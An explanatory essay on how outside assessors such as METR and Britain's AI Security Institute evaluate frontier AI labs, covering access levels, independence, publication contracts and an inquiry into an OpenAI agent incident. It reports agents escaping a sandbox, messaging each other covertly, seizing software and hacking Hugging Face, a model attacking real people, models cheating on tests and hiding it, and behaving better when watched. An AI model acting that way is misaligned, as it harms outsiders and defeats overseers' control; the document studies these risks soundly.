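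Industries may differ most in their incentives to be careful. Pilots can die in a crash, and a nuclear operator can lose a plant worth billions in an accident. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the lab. In this respect AI labs are more like chemical companies. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt those companies mainly through their shared reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

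Public anger can force an industry to improve, but often only after people have died. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and INPO and Responsible Care both followed accidents. Aviation is a partial exception. Its leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought the business couldn't reach its full potential without them. Some AI companies now ask for regulation on similar grounds. Even the best-designed audit needs someone willing to act on it. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the pollution limit barely changed during two years of honest audits, because the regulator seldom punished such small violations.

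## How far can outside assessors see into a lab, and what have they found?

The engineers in Gujarat could take their own readings from a factory's chimney. AI assessors can similarly run their own tests on a model that is on sale, but they need the lab's permission to see anything else. The access a lab grants therefore limits what they can fairly conclude.

### What each kind of access adds

Assessors with only public access use the same product as everyone else. They can find faults in it, but the lab's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. These assessors also can't warn anyone before the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these drawbacks in a guide to the kinds of access labs could offer.

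Suppose outside assessors send a public model 200 requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses them all. The assessors have learned that the safeguards stopped those requests, but not whether the model could help someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model. To find out, they need a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters switched off. If that version succeeds, the model can help with a cyberattack, although ordinary users may not be able to get that help.

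Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it helps assessors tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused or held back. It can also reveal dangerous reasoning behind a harmless-looking answer. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so finding nothing worrying in its chain of thought proves little by itself.

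Access to a model's internals helps assessors detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, assessors who ask 1,000 times have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the lab lets them read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, they can calculate how likely that answer is without having to see it. With full access, they can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain the model slightly, which can expose abilities that ordinary questions miss.

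Other evidence helps explain why a model behaves as it does and how the company works. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to trace misbehaviour to its cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Internal records can show whether a lab ran a test when it said it did, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure, neither of which can be established by testing a model.

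Assessors also need time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, assessors can do little more than run tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations lasting more than 20 working days, in which assessors could design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong.

Labs have reasons to limit this access. An assessor could leak a way around the safeguards, or unintentionally carry know-how from one lab to another. Even the probabilities mentioned above can help someone work out a model's size and design. Longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, though they admit that some technical tools for sharing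 a model safely are still slow and awkward.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues group these options into three access levels. At the first, assessors can question the model but learn little else about it, which might be enough for a minor update. The second adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial background information, and would suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. The third gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the assessment.

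At any of these levels, assessors who find a dangerous ability can be fairly sure that it exists. The level matters more when assessors find nothing, because a clean result at the first level may mean only that nobody asked the model in the right way, while one at the third is much better evidence that the ability isn't there. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. By Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, their levels match the three standards that the code mentions, which range from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods.

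Even with complete access to a model, assessors learn little about the company that runs it. The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to cover the company too. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be and how much dishonesty the audit could withstand. The table paraphrases the researchers' examples and gives their cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Assurance level | Time and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
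|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice; anything the lab hides |
| 2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | The lab's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
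| 3 (high) | Several years; millions of dollars a year | The lab has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the audit's own monitoring; tampered hardware |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | The lab is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and check that the model they tested is the one the company runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, given heavy investment in the necessary research. The fourth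 is meant partly for checking compliance with a future agreement between countries that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess what they examined correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. A lab might connect two systems that are safe on their own but dangerous together, or protect its public product well but have a riskier system elsewhere. Assessors who tested only the public version of Claude, for instance, could not have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

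### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to sabotage people's efforts in ways that lead to catastrophe. The first review, in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both the full draft of its report and the redacted version, so METR could judge the redactions, and it found them justified on balance. METR also asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents during the review.

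METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but thought parts of Anthropic's argument were overconfident. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't been precise about which tasks it meant, and that the claim didn't cover simple thoughts, such as noticing that a situation is a test. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable.

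The second review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again worked from an unredacted report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found that several supporting claims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned about Anthropic's tests for harmful tendencies, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

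METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It relied on similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. METR found gaps in Anthropic's argument by reading the full report, but it couldn't fill them because nobody had run the necessary experiments.

### Four companies at once

In both reviews, METR started from an argument that Anthropic had written. But for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the AI agents that the companies used internally in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

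The work had several stages. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which they had no right to approve. (The next section deals with the terms, which included a right to withdraw quietly.)

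METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, among other evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents. METR drew them from public reports, companies' private accounts and its own tests, so the count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that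 the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not estimate the probability of a rogue deployment. Still, no single lab's system card could have supported a conclusion about all four companies.

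METR had planned since at least the previous autumn to assess each company "as an entity", according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). An assessment triggered by a release can miss how a lab uses its models internally, and the permissions and monitoring that affect how dangerous that use is. Assessors on a regular timetable also don't have to fit their tests into the last days before a launch.

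Regular assessments only help if they are frequent enough. When METR published its report, the information about the agents was already two months old, and METR expected larger and more durable rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second industry-wide report appears to have come out by early December.

### A closer look at one company

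METR instead published a deeper study of Anthropic alone in November. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, including Model 2, which outsiders had known only from Anthropic's own description, and two later models.

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of general ability had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though these figures came from informal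 polls and interviews.

METR also compared the data with Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the report could not have discovered this themselves.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasons in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly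 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Another assessor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders would have no way to tell which conclusion was better.

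### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known government assessor. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but like METR it relies on voluntary agreements with the labs for access.

AISI tests models from many companies, so it can compare their safeguards, which a single lab can't easily do. In December 2025 it reported finding "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safeguards, for every system it had tested. Some systems were much harder to break than others, and the difference usually depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

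AISI's own tests have also revealed serious misbehaviour that the lab's tests did not. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press someone into approving it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

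In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. When the researchers edited its notes to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test, it attacked just as often. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

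Anthropic said, after its own analysis, that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but the incident happened at AISI, which wasn't using those systems. The episode also reflects badly on AISI's precautions, because a test of a dangerous ability should not let the model reach members of the public. Assessors who receive a version without safeguards take on some of the lab's responsibility for containing it.

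### What a test result can and can't show

An AISI test from December 2026 shows that even a clear result can be hard to interpret. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had expected the test to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

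The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. The network was small and had automated defences but no security team, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI therefore called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

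These caveats are compatible if readers distinguish a model's abilities from what an attacker could achieve with it. The test is strong evidence that the models can do original security research without human help, but much weaker evidence that a criminal with the public version could break into a well-defended company. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. That matters for what the public can do with the model, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about ability.

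In 2025, AISI similarly distinguished between models' ability to copy themselves across the internet in controlled tests and in real conditions. Their success rate in its tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them.

Cheating can also distort a score by making a model look more capable than it is, so assessors have to read the records of successful attempts as well as count them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, that all five cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The cheating is also useful evidence about how a model behaves when a task is hard.

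A test result may also fail to hold in ordinary use if the model behaved well because it suspected that someone was checking. Assessors can look for this suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but METR's first sabotage review warned that such simple thoughts might not appear there.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise assessors to treat a model's attack on someone as important evidence, even if a lab argues that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. They give this advice because Mythos 5 went on attacking after researchers told it that the target was real. A model that can convince itself that a situation is a test, despite being told otherwise, could do the same outside a test.

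Assessors could reduce some of these uncertainties with more realistic tests and longer access, but both take skilled people. Even if a lab offered full access to its models and records, assessors might not have enough staff to use it. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised money to pay them, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

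## Can an assessor be independent of the lab it depends on?

An assessor can be almost completely independent of a lab if it uses only the access that any customer has. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 with no company involvement. An assessor that wants more access needs the lab's cooperation.

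METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it still needs companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that maintaining good relationships with companies influenced its Frontier Risk Report on four of them. It let participants withdraw quietly, disputed the redactions they wanted only when it had relatively strong reasons, and sometimes chose not to make an unflattering claim.

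Payment is only one way for a lab to influence an assessor. A lab may also choose the assessor, set the scope of the work, edit or block the report, and end the assessor's access. The assessor's staff can have conflicts of interest if they still hold shares in a lab or hope to work at one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, expects developers to have a good deal of control. It says they may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves developers to judge what those times and depths are.

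### Approval before publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts for testing models before release. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to cover an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model and even the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

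METR worked under similar terms in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI retrained the model to be harmful, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked METR to review its methods. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI couldn't recall the model once people had copied it, so the review's scope left out the most important decision. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, so even a narrow review can improve a lab's work.

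One of METR's most urgent requests was for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. In its draft discussion of this request, METR mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI had METR remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed. Readers know the two versions differed but can't judge whether the differences mattered.

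When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to review and approve the summary before publication, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic had a general veto over METR's 2026 review of the company's argument about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic requested no specific redactions, and METR published its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate blunt criticism, at least from an assessor that agrees with its overall conclusion. But vetoes could still do harm. An assessor may soften a draft because it knows about the veto, and outsiders can't count the reports that labs have blocked.

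### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Most outside assessments have been short projects, but an embedded evaluator works inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

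As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

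Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced later that month, came fairly close to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports.

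Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there by invitation, while bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away.

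Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one on the top tier. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is on this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it needs approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. That is reasonable for technical details about weapons but less reasonable for SecureBio's overall verdict, especially given the long gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

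It isn't clear how much the embedded team has published. In its list of publications, METR doesn't attribute its two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report to the team, and it began work on its November study of Anthropic's research before the October announcement. That study criticised the company's own report, but much of the evidence was redacted. Such redactions can prevent readers from checking an assessor's conclusions even when the lab has given up its veto over them.

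### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

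The rules about employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule sensibly protects against rumours and honest mistakes, but the rule on who may talk is harder to defend. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Management would therefore know about the contact before the employee could complain about management to the assessors. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

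METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope. METR knows the subject from a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several new weaknesses in that monitoring. It published the results in October.

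The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It intends to follow up for about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect release decisions. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders can't test those models themselves.

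Goodfire, which makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the work, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps with training and reports mainly to the lab provides little oversight.

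The table compares Apollo's agreement with three of METR's arrangements.

| | METR's review of gpt-oss (2025) | METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research argument (2026) | METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Apollo inside OpenAI (from November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
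| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI | Anthropic, by writing the argument | Mainly METR, apart from excluded information | OpenAI and Apollo, by agreement |
| Who can edit or block the report? | OpenAI could do both | Anthropic could block it | Anthropic can redact set categories but not block it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Who can refuse further access? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
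| Who polices staff conflicts? | METR | METR | METR, under Anthropic's conditions | Apollo |

Apollo's terms are much better than the approval rights in OpenAI's older contracts, and OpenAI admitted four credible organisations voluntarily. But these arrangements still fall short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including intellectual property and "technical infeasibility". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI says embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

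Mowshowitz makes the more serious criticism that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None appears to have published results from the new agreements by early December, and Apollo's four months will last until about March 2027.

### What secrecy justifies

Labs have good reason to read a report before the public does, because an assessor might accidentally reveal a weakness in the safeguards, a step in making a weapon or a costly training method. Attackers may also find it easier to steal from a small non-profit than from a lab. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

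Assessors already accept strict limits on what they can disclose. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the few staff who know about an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename. METR also tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. An employee who sees something alarming therefore can't mention it in an interview, so the terms for METR's published reports matter even more.

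The labs' reasons for secrecy justify little more than deleting specific passages. A sentence such as "the evidence does not support the company's conclusion" reveals nothing useful to a terrorist or a rival, so secrecy can't justify a veto over a whole report. It also can't justify requiring approval from communications staff, because a security engineer can judge whether a paragraph would help a thief, and the communications department's job is to protect the company's image.

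A lab can protect its secrets and still disclose that it made redactions and on what terms it gave the assessor access. A ban on publishing any results about internal models is too broad, because an assessor could report that an unreleased model had deceived its users without explaining how the lab built it. Labs could tell employees which subjects to avoid instead of deciding which employees an assessor may meet.

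Checking accuracy is a better reason to show a lab a draft, but it doesn't require the lab's approval. METR sent companies the near-final Frontier Risk Report a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and corrected small errors and added information in response to their comments.

Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the same fact can be both a commercial secret and the best evidence of danger. For example, both honest and evasive labs might want to redact how fast their unreleased models are improving.

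### Money and people

METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it discloses, but this benefit is valuable and a lab could withdraw it.

An assessor that is independent of the labs may still depend on other funders. METR's supporters include funds that want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A sceptic might suspect that these funds prefer alarming results, just as labs prefer reassuring ones. However, METR has several times agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

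METR's funding has grown quickly. It was due to receive about $17 million from a single initiative in October 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other groups have also attracted large grants. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and tests models, lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

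These sums are tiny by the labs' standards. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. METR's $71 million is less than 0.4% of the lowest figure. OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times METR's sum for Goodfire.

The labs' wealth also makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes, its chief executive, has written that METR needs researchers who might otherwise work at frontier labs, so it has to compete with the labs' "skyrocketing" pay. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, so embedding six people at one company is a large commitment. It couldn't do the same at every frontier lab without growing much larger.

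### Would the remedies work?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year. That would pay for dozens of audits at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance, which they estimate would cost $1 million or more each.

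A fund like this would help assessors that need paying work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in established industries do. A common fund could provide that pay without making them depend on one client. The fund would do less for METR, which already refuses the labs' money and still held back some criticism to keep their cooperation. Contributions would also have to be compulsory, or a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

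Having someone other than the lab choose the assessor would deal with another part of the problem. Random assignment was practical in the Gujarat trial because dozens of audit firms were available. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accrediting evaluators and using brokers to match them with companies, which suits a small field better. A broker could consider expertise as well as independence. The lab might still object to an assessor on specific security grounds, but it shouldn't be able to keep objecting until it gets a friendly one.

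Publication rights are the easiest contract term to fix now, because Anthropic has already agreed with METR on most of what is needed. A good contract would list the permitted grounds for redaction, set a deadline for the lab's comments and let the assessor describe what was redacted. METR has asked developers for timely publication and openness about redactions. It says its staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If the two sides dispute a trade secret, they could show the full text to a government institute such as AISI, which could tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusion without revealing the secret.

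Rules on staff moving between assessors and labs need more care. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, and that someone working for an assessor might later take a job at a company they had evaluated. Assessors can reasonably keep people with shares in a lab away from work on that lab, and require a gap before someone joins a company they have just assessed. A long ban on hiring former lab employees would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. The labs' idea of barring evaluators from working at two companies at once makes sense for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make each assessor depend on a single lab.

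None of these measures guarantees an assessor's access after a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A contract could also promise a minimum period of access, such as two years, so that an assessor could publish criticism early in that period without fear of immediately losing access. Afterward, a lab with no legal duty to accept outside assessment could still decline to renew the contract.

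## What did the outside inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the incident and three outside investigators published theirs, so readers can compare the company's explanation of its own failure with an outside one.

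### Seven questions about the models

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. OpenAI didn't pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of its models for free. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators would try to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

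OpenAI asked for the last question, which was a reasonable addition because the test had contributed to the incident. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. But all seven questions were about the models or the test, and none was about what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

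OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

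OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. Almost everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of their findings. It withheld details of how it had trained and used the main model, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

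The agreement put these subjects out of scope:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate
- how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly, and whether its planned remedies would work
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

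OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. That left out earlier misbehaviour in training, as well as the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

### What OpenAI admitted

The company's report covers much that the investigators had no mandate to examine. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in software they shared. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the unauthorised access.

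On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, where agents were again passing messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the shared software, and OpenAI took it offline. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood how significant the agents' messages were.

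OpenAI learned about the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July. The next day, as a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look into unusual activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it realised that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

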